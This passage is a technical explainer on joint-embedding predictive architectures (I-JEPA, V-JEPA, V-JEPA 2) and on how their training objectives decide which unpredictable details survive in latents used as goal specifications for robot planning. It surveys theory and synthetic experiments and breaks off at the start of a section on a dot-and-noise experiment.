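# Predictive Joint-Embedding Models as Goal Specifications: What Happens to Unpredictable Detail

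## How latent prediction is trained and how a latent becomes a goal

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a neural-network design for learning from images and video without human labels. During training, part of each image or clip is hidden, and the network learns to predict a set of numbers that another network computes from the hidden part. Older methods of this kind predict the hidden pixels themselves, whereas a JEPA can ignore some of what those pixels contain. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Researchers at Meta later built versions for still images (I-JEPA, 2023) and video (V-JEPA, 2024, and V-JEPA 2, 2025). They also used V-JEPA 2 to control a robot arm. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and a program searches for movements whose predicted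 result is close to it. The program measures closeness using the computed numbers, so any detail missing from those numbers is also missing from the goal.

### The parts, on one photograph

If the right half of a mug is covered in a photograph of a kitchen table, the uncovered part of the photograph is the context and the covered part is the target. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a latent (often called an "embedding" or "representation"), which here means a grid of vectors, one for each small square of the image. A predictor is a second network that estimates the target's latent from the context's latent and the positions of the covered squares. In Meta's models, both networks are vision transformers, a standard type of network that cuts an image into square patches and computes each patch's vector using information from all the other patches it receives.

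Much of the covered half can be predicted from the uncovered half. The rim continues its curve, and the glaze is probably the same colour all the way round. But the uncovered half doesn't show whether the glaze is chipped on the covered side, or whose name is printed there.

A model that reconstructs pixels must predict a colour for every covered point, even where several answers are possible. The output with the lowest squared error is then their average, so a covered name that the model can't predict comes out as a blur and adds to the loss however long training continues. In latent prediction, a trained network also computes the target, so training can lower the loss by changing the target as well as by improving the prediction. If the encoder leaves the name out of the latent, failing to predict the name no longer adds to the loss.

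The largest encoder in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) produces a latent that contains more numbers than the frame it encodes. A frame of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 colour values, and the encoder turns it into a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 numbers in all. If this encoder drops a detail, the cause is the training objective rather than the size of the latent.

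### I-JEPA: hidden blocks of one image

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduces the image version, which uses two copies of the encoder. Gradient descent trains the context encoder, and the teacher encoder, a slowly updated copy, supplies the targets.

In each training step the teacher encoder processes the whole image and outputs one vector per patch. The procedure picks four rectangular blocks from this grid at random, each covering 15 to 20 percent of the image, and these are the targets. It then picks one large context block, covering 85 to 100 percent of the image, and cuts away everything that overlaps a target. The context encoder processes what remains. For each target block the predictor receives the context latent plus one mask token per hidden patch. A mask token is a placeholder: a learned vector, the same for every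 patch, with a code for the patch's position added to it. The predictor outputs one vector $\hat{s}_j$ for each hidden patch $j$. With $s_j$ for the teacher's vector and $B_i$ for the patches in block $i$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j\in B_i}\lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j\rVert_2^2 .$$

The teacher processes the complete image before the procedure cuts the blocks out of its output. The target vector for a patch showing part of a handle can therefore reflect that the handle belongs to a mug. The I-JEPA paper calls this order crucial for getting targets that describe objects and not just local texture.

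The choice of blocks matters at least as much. The team trained the same network with different masks, then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen latents using 1 percent of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The classifier reached 54.2 percent accuracy with the four-block scheme, but only 17.6 percent when a random 60 percent of the patches were hidden instead. So what the encoder learns to represent depends heavily on which parts of a picture it must predict from which others.

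In a separate comparison with a larger network, the team replaced the latent targets with pixels, and accuracy fell from 66.9 to 40.7 percent even though the pixel version trained for longer. This is good evidence that latent targets help a classifier name the object in a photograph. It doesn't show whether the latent kept the chip in the mug's glaze, because a classifier can recognize the mug from a latent with or without that detail.

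### V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2: hidden blocks of a clip

Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, applied the method to video and named the result V-JEPA. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues kept the objective but increased the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos and images and the encoder from 300 million to one billion parameters.

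1. Cut the clip into small boxes of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames. A V-JEPA clip of 16 frames gives 1,568 of them.
2. Mask: drop about 90 percent of the boxes.
3. Encode the boxes that are left.
4. Add a mask token for each dropped box, carrying its position in space and time.
5. Predict a vector for each dropped box.
6. Run the teacher encoder on the complete clip and take the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences, between its vectors and the predicted ones. Only the dropped boxes count.

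Written out, with $y$ for the full clip, $x$ for its visible part and $M$ for the number of dropped boxes, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{dropped}}\bigl\lVert \hat{s}_k-\mathrm{sg}(s_k)\bigr\rVert_1,\qquad \hat{s}=P_\phi\bigl(E_\theta(x),\Delta_y\bigr),\qquad s=E_{\bar\theta}(y).$$

$E_\theta$ is the encoder, $P_\phi$ the predictor, $\Delta_y$ the mask tokens and $E_{\bar\theta}$ the teacher encoder. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that the training algorithm treats the teacher's output as a constant and does not adjust any weights through it.

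Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the predictor could easily fill in a patch hidden in one frame by copying it from the next. Bardes and colleagues prevent this by extending each masked block "across the entire temporal dimension of the video". They use two kinds of mask, one with eight blocks that each cover 15 percent of the frame and one with two blocks that each cover 70 percent. V-JEPA 2 has the same arrangement, and its published settings make every block span the full clip, which lasts four seconds in the main phase of training and up to sixteen in the last phase.

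A static detail under the mask, such as the name on a mug filmed by a fixed camera, therefore appears in no frame of the context, so the model cannot recover it. But if somebody lifts the mug out of the masked region, or the camera pans, the name is visible for part of the clip, and an encoder that records it makes the hidden frames easier to predict. Nothing moves in a still photograph, so a detail under the mask stays hidden. Photographs make up a quarter of V-JEPA 2's training samples, and Assran and colleagues feed in each ImageNet picture as a video of sixteen identical frames.

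Pretraining therefore mostly teaches the predictor to fill in hidden regions, and only incidentally to forecast, because the predictor receives the surroundings of each hidden region from the same moments in time. Bardes and colleagues also tried a forecasting variant, in which the context came only from the first part of the clip. They tested it on Something-Something v2, a set of short videos that a classifier can tell apart only by their motion. Accuracy was 67.4 percent with the standard masks, 63.6 percent with the first twelve frames as context, and 49.8 percent with the first six.

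On video, latent targets have a modest advantage over pixel targets. The same authors trained a matched pair of networks, one with each kind of target. On Kinetics-400, where the objects in view are often enough to identify the action, the network with latent targets reached 73.7 percent accuracy and the one with pixel targets reached 68.6. On Something-Something v2, the two were nearly equal, at 66.2 and 66.0 percent.

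### How the teacher discourages collapse

If the encoder gave every input the same latent, a predictor that always output that latent would have zero loss, but the latents would be useless. This failure is called collapse. Training could lead directly to collapse if there were a single encoder and gradients flowed through both sides of the loss.

The stop-gradient removes the direct path, because the encoder can no longer lower the loss by changing the target in the same step. The targets do change over time, but slowly. After each step the teacher's weights move a little towards the encoder's:

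$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta+(1-m)\,\theta .$$

In V-JEPA 2 the coefficient $m$ is 0.99925, so the teacher covers 0.075 percent of the remaining gap per step.

Bardes and colleagues adapt an older argument for why this should work. Under an L1 loss, an optimal predictor outputs the median of the target values that occur with a given context latent. The remaining loss is the spread of the targets around that median. Because the targets are fixed for the moment, the encoder can reduce the spread only by making the context latent more informative about them, and a constant latent carries no information about them. The slow teacher is meant to keep the predictor near its optimum by giving it time to catch up. Bardes and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and work it out for one-dimensional latents, leaving out the mask positions. A fully collapsed encoder still has zero loss under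 the formula above, so avoiding collapse depends on the path that training takes.

Collapse and useful abstraction both arise because latents are easier to predict when they leave out information. An encoder can leave out the name on a mug or the mug itself, and a collapsed encoder leaves out everything. With the stop-gradient in place, this pressure acts only indirectly. The objective does little to preserve a detail that never helps to predict anything, and the teacher, an average of past encoders, later loses what the encoder has lost. Bardes and colleagues write that latent prediction has "the flexibility to eliminate irrelevant or unpredictable pixel-level details". The objective permits this omission, but proofs and experiments are needed to establish whether training produces it, and for which details.

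*MJEPA* (2026), which trains one model on sound and video together, still uses both the stop-gradient and the averaged teacher. The survey *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes this asymmetry between the two branches as central to preventing collapse. *Human-JEPA* (2026) lists two recent alternatives, LeJEPA and LeWorldModel, which constrain the statistical distribution of the latents. That is closer to what LeCun had in mind in 2022, when the favoured method was VICReg. Its loss has one term that keeps every component of the latent varying across inputs and another that keeps the components from duplicating each other.

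### Why the designers want detail to go

LeCun starts from the claim that predicting every pixel of every future frame is "essentially impossible". He gives the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond as examples, and considers it a considerable advantage of a JEPA that it can ignore such details. Assran and colleagues make the same case for V-JEPA 2. They say the approach learns the predictable aspects of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and ignores the exact place of each blade of grass in a field or each leaf on a tree. They make this claim about the objective in their introduction, as motivation rather than as a measured result.

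The original papers include pictures that provide some evidence. The I-JEPA team trained a separate generative model to turn the predictor's output back into images, and drew several samples for each output. Whatever stays the same across samples must be in the prediction. The back of a bird and the roof of a car came out in the correct pose every time, while fine detail and background varied. Bardes and colleagues did something similar for video and found consistent motion. These pictures show that the predictor does not recover fine detail from a partial view. They do not show what the encoder records from a full view, which is what a goal image always provides.

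LeCun's original design also had a place for information that is unpredictable but important. For a car approaching a fork in the road, the latents describe the car's position, orientation and velocity, and leave out the roadside trees and the texture of the sidewalk. Which branch the car will take is as unpredictable as the trees' leaves, but it matters, so the predictor gets an extra variable whose value can mean "left" or "right". The encoder can therefore omit unpredictable information, or the extra variable can hold it. In V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 pretraining, the predictor's only extra input is the position of the hidden boxes, so it has no variable that can hold such information. LeCun's position paper also relies on explicit loss terms that maximise the information in the latents, so that the encoder ignores no more than it has to. The V-JEPA loss has no such terms.

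Descriptions of the idea often conflate irrelevance with unpredictability. On a lecture slide, LeCun (2025) writes that "irrelevant and unpredictable information" disappears from the representation. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* illustrates the aim with a driver, who needs to anticipate the other cars but not the individual leaves beside the road. Meta's announcement of I-JEPA contrasts "irrelevant details" with "high-level predictable concepts". LeCun is more careful in the position paper, where he writes that the training criteria balance completeness and predictability, and that the architecture implicitly determines what goes unrepresented. Getting the latents to contain what a class of tasks needs is a further step, for which he suggests training extra outputs on variables already known to matter.

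### Invariance, unpredictability and relevance

An encoder is invariant to a detail if changing that detail leaves the latent unchanged, just as a bathroom scale gives the same reading whether your socks are red or blue. Trained networks are seldom exactly invariant, so the practical question is how far the latent moves.

A detail is unpredictable if the context given to the predictor does not determine it. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports an example LeCun gave in conversation, of a pen balanced on a hand. When the hand lets go, the pen will certainly fall, but nobody can tell in which direction. Once it starts to lean, anyone can tell where it will land. Whether a detail is unpredictable therefore depends on the context, the time step and the side information available. The name on the mug, for example, is unpredictable only while the mask covers it.

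A detail is relevant to a goal if changing it would change whether the person who set the goal accepts the outcome, or which action is right. Suppose you show a friend a photograph of a laid dinner table and ask them to set the table the same way. The placement of the forks is relevant because you will object if they end up on the wrong side, but the creases in the napkins are irrelevant because you won't object if they differ.

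Unpredictability thus depends on the data and the mask, relevance on what a person wants, and invariance on the weights that training produced. By definition, a detail can have any one of these properties without the others. Fallen leaves, for example, are unpredictable, and they are irrelevant to the driver in Meta's example but relevant to someone who wants the lawn raked.

### From a goal image to a goal latent

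To set a goal, a person photographs the desired outcome, and the trained encoder turns the photograph into the goal latent. Assran and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained an action-conditioned world model on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given the current latent and a candidate series of arm movements, this model predicts the latent of the scene that would follow. The planner searches for the movements that minimise the planning energy, which is the L1 distance between the predicted latent and the goal latent. The arm carries out the first movement, and the planner then plans again from a new camera image.

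LeCun (2026) says the agents of his company, AMI Labs, use the same general scheme, in which a world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions and a search finds actions that accomplish the task.

The V-JEPA 2 planner receives no human-written reward or verbal description, so the goal latent is its only specification of what the person wants. Assran and colleagues accept that such a planner can do no better than the information in its latents allows. Suppose the encoder has become invariant to the name on a mug because nothing around the name ever helped to predict it. Photographs of Anna's mug and Ben's mug in the same spot on a shelf would then produce the same goal latent, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. We need to find out whether trained encoders discard details that the context does not determine and, where they do, whether the person who chose the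 goal image would miss those details.

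## What the mathematics says is kept and dropped

Suppose the visible half of the mug determines everything about the covered half except whether its glaze is chipped. Let $b=1$ if it is chipped and $b=0$ if it is not, and suppose one in ten mugs with this visible half has such a chip. The predictor receives the same context every time, so it has to output the same guess $a$.

I-JEPA's loss is the squared error, or L2. Averaged over the mugs it is

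$$0.1\,(1-a)^2+0.9\,a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a=0.1$, the mean of $b$. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 use the absolute error, or L1. For any guess between 0 and 1, its average is

$$0.1\,(1-a)+0.9\,a=0.1+0.8\,a,$$

which is smallest at $a=0$, the median of $b$. So the L2 predictor outputs a faint trace of a chip for every mug, and the L1 predictor outputs exactly what it would if no mug were ever chipped. In general, the best L2 prediction is the conditional mean, the average of the targets that occur with a given context, and the best L1 prediction is their conditional median. For a feature that is either there or not, the median is all or nothing. If the feature is present less than half the time, the best L1 prediction is that it is absent.

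The same holds for a latent with many numbers. Suppose a chip shifts the target latent from $u$ to $u+v$. The L1 loss adds up a separate error for each number, so the best prediction uses the median of each number, which gives $u$. With three or more possible outcomes, the medians together may match none of them. If three names are equally likely and the encoder represents them as (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the best L1 prediction is (0,0,0). A later study applied the median argument to CT scans.

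So far we have described only what the predictor outputs when part of the mug is hidden. A goal image shows the whole mug, so for planning we need to know whether the encoder still represents a visible chip after training in which the predictor repeatedly failed to predict hidden ones.

### What a failed prediction does to the encoder

The average squared loss splits into two parts. With $s$ for the target latent, $\hat s$ for the prediction and $m$ for the conditional mean,

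$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat s-s\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat s-m\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert s-m\rVert^2 .$$

Training the predictor can reduce $\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat s-m\rVert^2$ to zero. The remainder, $\mathbb{E}\lVert s-m\rVert^2$, is the spread of the targets around their mean, and no predictor can reduce it. For the chip, this spread is $0.09\,\lVert v\rVert^2$.

Individual mugs still produce gradients. At $a=0.1$, a chipped mug pushes the guess up with strength 1.8, and each unchipped mug pushes it down with strength 0.2. If one mug in ten is chipped, its upward push cancels the nine downward ones. With a stop-gradient, the context encoder affects the loss only through the prediction, so its average gradient from the chip is also zero. The remaining error appears in the loss curve as a constant and does not train the encoder to record the chip or to drop it.

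Some newer designs have no stop-gradient, so gradients flow through the target too. In these designs the remainder does affect training, because the encoder can reduce $0.09\,\lVert v\rVert^2$ by shrinking $v$, making the chip count for less in the latent. To prevent everything from shrinking, these designs add a regulariser, a loss term that holds the latent's overall distribution to a fixed shape. If the encoder makes the chip count for less, it must then make some other feature count for more.

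V-JEPA uses the stop-gradient but has no such regulariser. But its encoder also processes mugs whose chips are visible and therefore part of the context. Whether the encoder keeps a visible chip in its representation depends on whether the chip helps predict anything else.

### Features judged one at a time

In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) use networks that only multiply, so that they can solve the training process exactly. Their encoder is a stack of $L$ linear layers, the predictor is one more linear layer, and a stop-gradient holds the target constant. They compare this model with a masked autoencoder, which has the same layers but predicts the hidden data itself.

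Each feature has a value $x$ in the context and a value $y$ in the target. The covariance $\lambda=\mathbb{E}[xy]$ measures how strongly the two values vary together. The regression coefficient $\rho=\lambda/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $x$, gives the expected change in $y$ for each unit of change in $x$. A feature with a lot of random variation can have a high covariance and still have a low $\rho$.

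Let $w$ be the weight with which the encoder passes the feature on. Starting from a small value, it changes during training according to

$$\dot w=\lambda\,w^{3-1/L}-\sigma^2w^3\quad\text{(latent target)},\qquad \dot w=\lambda\,w^{2-1/L}-\sigma^2w^3\quad\text{(data target)}.$$

The equations differ only in one exponent, but the weights end up in very different places. Setting $\dot w=0$ gives a final weight of $\rho^{L}$ for the latent target and $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for the data target. For a predictable feature with $\rho=0.9$ and a noisy one with $\rho=0.3$, the final weights are:

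| Encoder depth | What the network predicts | Weight at ρ = 0.9 | Weight at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | latent | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 layer | data | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 5 layers | latent | 0.59 | 0.0024 |
| 5 layers | data | 0.92 | 0.37 |

With five layers and a latent target, the predictable feature has 243 times the weight of the noisy one, compared with 2.5 times with a data target. A sensitive enough probe could still read the noisy feature because its weight isn't zero, but the feature would contribute almost nothing to the distance between two latents.

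For a visible chip that predicts nothing, $\lambda$ is zero, the edge of what the theorem covers. Only the term $-\sigma^2w^3$ remains, so the weight shrinks. The predictor multiplies everything it receives by some nonzero number, so an uninformative feature adds noise to the prediction, and gradient descent reduces that noise by shrinking the feature's weight. The shrinkage slows over time. Getting from 1 to 0.01 takes about a hundred times as long as getting from 1 to 0.1, so a network whose training stops early can still keep useless features.

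The target also affects the order of learning. Littwin and colleagues trained both models on artificial data in which the features with the highest covariance had the lowest regression coefficients ($\rho$). The masked autoencoder learned the high-covariance features first, while the latent model learned the high-$\rho$ features first. For a simple model of video, where each frame is a sum of slowly flickering images plus noise, they derive $\rho=\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2/(\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2+\lVert v\rVert^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the correlation between an image's brightness in one frame and the next. An image of unit size with $\gamma=0.99$ and a noise level of 1 has $\rho=0.50$. A less steady image of the same size, with $\gamma=0.95$ and a noise level of 0.5, has $\rho=0.76$, so the latent model favours it.

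This result depends on the assumption that the covariances are diagonal, which means that a feature in the context can predict only the same feature in the target. For example, a chip can predict a chip but not a leak. According to the paper's limitations section, real data probably depart significantly from this assumption.

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, also study linear networks and judge each feature by itself, but for a different kind of training. A person picks transformations that should not matter, such as small changes of colour. The encoder receives two transformed copies of each image and learns to give them similar latents, under a constraint that keeps the latent's components varied and uncorrelated. They compare this with reconstructing the original image from a transformed copy.

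Their closed-form solutions reduce to a score for each feature. Let $r$ be the feature's variance across images and $t$ the variance that the transformations add to it. The encoder keeps the features with the highest scores, as many as it has room for, where the score is

$$\frac{r}{r+t}\ \text{ when matching latents,}\qquad \frac{r}{\sqrt{r+t}}\ \text{ when reconstructing.}$$

When the encoder matches latents, a feature's score depends only on the share of its variance that survives the transformations, not on its size. A wanted feature with variance $r=1$, to which the transformations add $t=0.25$, scores 0.8 for latents and 0.89 for reconstruction. Suppose the input also has a nuisance feature with $r=100$, such as a busy background, and the transformations double its variance. The nuisance scores 0.5 for latents, below the wanted feature, so the encoder drops it. It scores 7.1 for reconstruction,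 so an encoder trained that way keeps it. Reconstruction would drop the nuisance only if the transformations added a variance of more than 12,400, compared with just over 25 for latents.

Reconstruction has the advantage when the nuisance is faint ($r=0.01$). If the transformations don't vary the nuisance, it scores 0.1 under reconstruction and is dropped, but it scores a perfect 1 under latent prediction and displaces the wanted feature. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant features are weak and good transformations are hard to find, and latent prediction when the irrelevant features are strong. A supervised learner with enough labels eventually learns to ignore the nuisance, but both self-supervised methods need the transformations to vary it by some minimum amount, however many images there are.

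They also tested trained deep networks on images with added corruptions. A linear classifier's accuracy fell by an average of 25.1 percent from the mildest corruption to the worst for a masked autoencoder, compared with 10.5 percent for DINO and 12.4 percent for BYOL, two methods that match latents. This agrees with the theory for strong noise that everyone would want removed. In DINO and BYOL, the person who chooses the transformations decides in advance what is irrelevant, whereas V-JEPA uses a random mask instead.

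### Predictive closure: features judged as a set

In a simple example, a traffic light takes a random colour at each time step, and a cyclist rides or stops at the next step according to that colour. A method that scores each feature's predictability separately would drop the light because its colour is unpredictable, even though that colour is the only basis for predicting what the cyclist will do.

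Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove a result about whole sets of features instead. They measure information in terms of entropy, written $H$: a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely pictures have 2 bits. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Let $S$ be a set of features and $Y_t(S)$ their joint values at time $t$. A set is feasible if some encoder can represent all of it and its entropy exactly fills the latent. Then an ideally trained encoder represents the set

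$$S^\star\in\arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I\bigl(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\bigr).$$

The quantity on the right is the set's predictive information, the number of bits its present values give about its next values. They call the winning set the predictive closure.

The proof has three steps:

1. The regulariser gives every encoder's latent the same distribution, and therefore the same entropy $H(P)$.
2. The mutual information between the current and the next latent equals $H(P)$ minus the uncertainty that remains about the next latent once the current one is known. If the prediction errors are Gaussian with an equal variance $\sigma_f$ in each of the $k$ directions, the lowest achievable loss is $k\sigma_f$ and the remaining uncertainty is $\tfrac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_f)$ plus a constant. Both rise and fall with $\sigma_f$, so the encoder with the lowest loss is also the one with the most mutual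 information.
3. The latent and the full set of features readable from it determine each other, so the set's predictive information is the same as the latent's.

If the errors are not Gaussian, step 2 gives only a lower bound on predictive information. Reducing the loss raises this bound, but the encoder with the lowest loss does not necessarily have the most predictive information.

Maximising predictive information is the same as minimising the sum

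$$\underbrace{H\bigl(Y_{t+1}(S)\mid X_t\bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}}+\underbrace{I\bigl(X_t;\,Y_{t+1}(S)\mid Y_t(S)\bigr)}_{\text{predictive leakage}},$$

where $X_t$ is the complete current observation. Aleatoric uncertainty is what nobody could predict about the set's next values even with everything in view. Predictive leakage is what the observation does reveal about them but the set itself has left out. The light adds aleatoric uncertainty because of its own random future, and it removes leakage if the cyclist is in the set.

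Suppose the light is red or green with equal probability, and the cyclist copies it one step later. A poster on the wall behind them shows one of four designs and stays the same throughout the clip. The latent can hold 2 bits.

| Features in the latent | Entropy | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light and cyclist | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
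| cyclist and half the poster | 2 bits | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| light and half the poster | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| whole poster | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |

The encoder keeps the poster because the light and the cyclist together take up the same 2 bits but give only 1 bit of predictive information, since the light's next colour is unpredictable. The formula doesn't depend on what the latent will be used for, so the encoder keeps the poster even though a person crossing the road would rather know about the light.

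If the poster were a screen of random static, with a new pattern at each step, it would give 0 bits and the latent would hold the light and the cyclist instead. The light's current colour alone gives no information about its next colour. Because the cyclist copies a random light, the cyclist's current move alone gives no information about the next move either. Together, the light and the cyclist give 1 bit. Whether an encoder keeps an unpredictable feature therefore depends on what that feature helps to predict and on what else in the scene competes for space in the latent.

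When features evolve independently, each contributes a fixed amount regardless of which others are in the set. If they also take up equal space, the encoder keeps the most predictable ones, which agrees with the older per-feature results.

The length of the time step also matters, because anything that changes slowly relative to it looks predictable. Suppose the light takes a new random colour only once in ten steps on average. Its present colour then gives 0.71 bits of information about its colour at the next step, where before it gave none, even though the light still follows no pattern.

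Information that the predictor receives separately from the latent can also change the result. If the predictor is given the light's current colour, a latent with the cyclist and half the poster no longer has any leakage and does as well as one with the whole poster. A robot's action is another example of such information. Levy and colleagues infer that training with actions should favour the features that an agent can affect, but they have not tested this with real actions. Even if they are right, V-JEPA 2 could not benefit, because its encoder was already frozen when training with the robot's actions began. Levy and colleagues test several other consequences of the theorem by training small networks on synthetic image sequences.

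### When the latent has room for everything

The closure theorem assumes that the latent is too small for the observation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, analyses one case where it is just large enough. The world has $n$ independent variables with Gaussian distributions. At each step, a variable keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value and the rest is fresh noise. The encoder sees a scrambled, nonlinear version of these variables, such as an image, and outputs $n$ numbers. Training pulls the latents of successive observations together, and a regulariser holds the $n$ numbers to independent Gaussian distributions. The paper proves that the only encoders that reach the minimum loss recover all $n$ variables, up to a rotation.

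This holds for any $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With $\rho=0.1$ the variables are nearly unpredictable, but the encoder still keeps every one. The regulariser requires all $n$ outputs to vary, so if the encoder dropped a variable, it would have to output some nonlinear function of the variables instead, such as a square. Any such replacement would be even less predictable than the variable it replaced. For a square, the correlation from one step to the next is $\rho^2$, or 0.01.

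Training never quite reaches the minimum, and Klindt and colleagues also bound how far the latent can then deviate from a linear copy of the variables. The bound is the gap between the loss and its minimum, divided by $2\rho(1-\rho)$. The same gap therefore allows about 25 times as much deviation at $\rho=0.01$ as at $\rho=0.5$, so the guarantee is weakest for the details that are hardest to predict.

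The theorem's conditions are strict. For worlds of this general kind, the guarantee provably holds only if the variables are Gaussian, and a variable for whether a chip is present is far from Gaussian. The latent must have exactly as many numbers as the world has variables. All the variables must also be equally predictable, so the theorem doesn't cover cases like the poster competing with the light. But it shows that unpredictability alone doesn't force an encoder to drop a detail. The encoder drops it when the loss allows the space to be used for something better or left unused.

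### Allowing for several possible futures

The best single prediction for the chip is a compromise between two outcomes, and researchers have proposed letting the predictor represent both.

With the extra variable from LeCun's 2022 design, here called $z$, the prediction for the mug becomes $u+zv$. During training the target is available, so the program can use the $z$ that fits best, 1 for a chipped mug and 0 for an intact one. This removes the error, so recording chips no longer adds $0.09\,\lVert v\rVert^2$ to the encoder's loss. LeCun also limits how much information $z$ may carry. If it could carry a whole latent, the predictor could copy the answer from $z$ without using the context.

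In the traffic example, a one-bit $z$ that carries the light's next colour removes the bit of aleatoric uncertainty. Keeping the light and the cyclist then scores the same as keeping the poster, but if training also penalises the use of $z$, keeping the poster scores better again. So $z$ removes a penalty for keeping the unpredictable feature without adding a reward. When the model is in use, there is no target to read $z$ from, so a planner has to try the possible values or sample them.

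Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, takes a probabilistic route. Despite the similar name, this is not Meta's video model. The squared loss of a JEPA is equivalent to assuming that the target follows a Gaussian distribution of fixed width around the prediction. In Huang's variational JEPA, published in January 2026, the predictor outputs a whole distribution $p$ over target latents, the teacher encoder outputs a distribution $q$, and training minimises

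$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\bigl[-\log p(s\mid\text{context})\bigr]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from a standard Gaussian. How much this helps with the chip depends on the kind of distribution. A single Gaussian with an adjustable width would centre on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which describes no actual mug. A mixture can give the correct answer by putting 90 percent of its weight on "intact" and 10 percent on "chipped".

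The encoder can still drop the chip even if the predictor can express this uncertainty. Even with the perfect mixture, the average of $-\log p$ includes the chip's entropy of 0.47 bits, and an encoder that ignores chips removes that term. The KL term is smallest when $q$ is the same for every input, so it doesn't favor keeping the chip either. Huang proves a proposition to this effect and considers it an advantage that the objective permits latents without the unpredictable part, while reconstruction forces the model to retain it. Huang also proves that complete collapse can't occur at the best solution, but the theorem assumes that the teacher already gives different outputs for different targets.

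The distribution does help with planning. Suppose the goal is to have the mug at position 0. One push sends it to $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and another reliably leaves it at 0.2. The mean outcome of the risky push is 0, so a planner that uses only the mean chooses it. A planner that samples outcomes chooses the reliable push, because its average squared error is 0.04, compared with 1 for the risky push. Huang proves that planning on the mean is enough when the prediction is Gaussian, its spread doesn't depend on the action, and the objective is quadratic. The two pushes violate the condition on spread, and V-JEPA 2's planner violates the condition on the objective because it uses L1 distance.

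Huang's own experiment tests how well the models filter out noise. A four-number signal is mixed into twenty observed numbers, together with a slowly drifting distractor. At the highest noise level, a linear readout of the ordinary JEPA's prediction explained 93 percent of the variance in the signal, compared with 87 percent for the variational version and 50 and 58 percent for two models that reconstruct or predict the observations. Both kinds of JEPA filter out the distractor, and the ordinary one does so slightly better. The system never branches into distinct futures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variational version would represent a chip, or a fork in the road, better than the ordinary one.

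### Where the theorems stop

None of these theorems covers V-JEPA 2. Littwin and colleagues include the stop-gradient, but their networks are linear and the target comes from the current encoder rather than a slowly averaged teacher. Others have applied the result to real networks only as an analogy. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), a paper on analysing EEG recordings, cites it with the caveat that it "is not a theorem about our specific encoder". The networks that Van Assel and colleagues analyse are also linear, and they learn from transformed copies of an image under an explicit constraint on the latent.

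The closure theorem allows nonlinear networks, but its first step needs a regulariser that fixes the latent's entropy. V-JEPA 2 relies instead on its teacher and the stop-gradient, which do not fix it. *LeJEPA* (2025), which introduced the regulariser that Levy and colleagues use, lists teacher networks with stop-gradients among several safeguards against collapse, and finds that each safeguard has at least two of four weaknesses. The four include a loss that a degenerate latent can satisfy and a lack of theoretical guarantees. All the exact results also use squared error, whereas V-JEPA 2 trains with L1.

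Masking changes what is predictable. The theorem is about predicting the next moment from the present one, whereas V-JEPA 2 mostly fills in hidden regions. If the mask covers the traffic light for the whole clip and leaves the cyclist visible, each move of the cyclist reveals what colour the light was one step earlier. A good predictor can therefore recover the colour in every frame but the last, even though the colour is random when forecast from earlier frames.

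V-JEPA 2's latent also holds so many numbers that features need not compete for space as they do in a 2-bit latent. If a regulariser forced all those numbers to carry independent information, the extra capacity would make rare details more likely to be kept. V-JEPA 2 has no such regulariser, so many of its numbers can repeat information contained in others. An encoder of this size could record the chip or describe the mug's outline several times over, and the training loss would be similar in both cases.

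## Experiments in small synthetic worlds

The theorems describe idealised training, so researchers have also trained small JEPAs on artificial videos. These models predict the next frame's latent from the current one, as in the closure theorem. The experimenters write the rules of the videos, so they know which details the current frame determines and which depend on chance. After training, they freeze the encoder and train a probe, a small network trained to read one feature, such as a dot's position, from the latent. If a good probe does no better than guessing, the encoder has dropped the feature.

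### A dot in front of noise

Sobal and colleagues, including LeCun, described an early experiment in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). They made 17-frame videos of a blurred dot moving around a 28-by-28-pixel square. The predictor received each movement of the dot as an action, so nothing about the dot's path was uncertain. Behind the dot they placed either random pixel noise or a photograph, which changed every frame in half of the experiments and only between videos in the other half.

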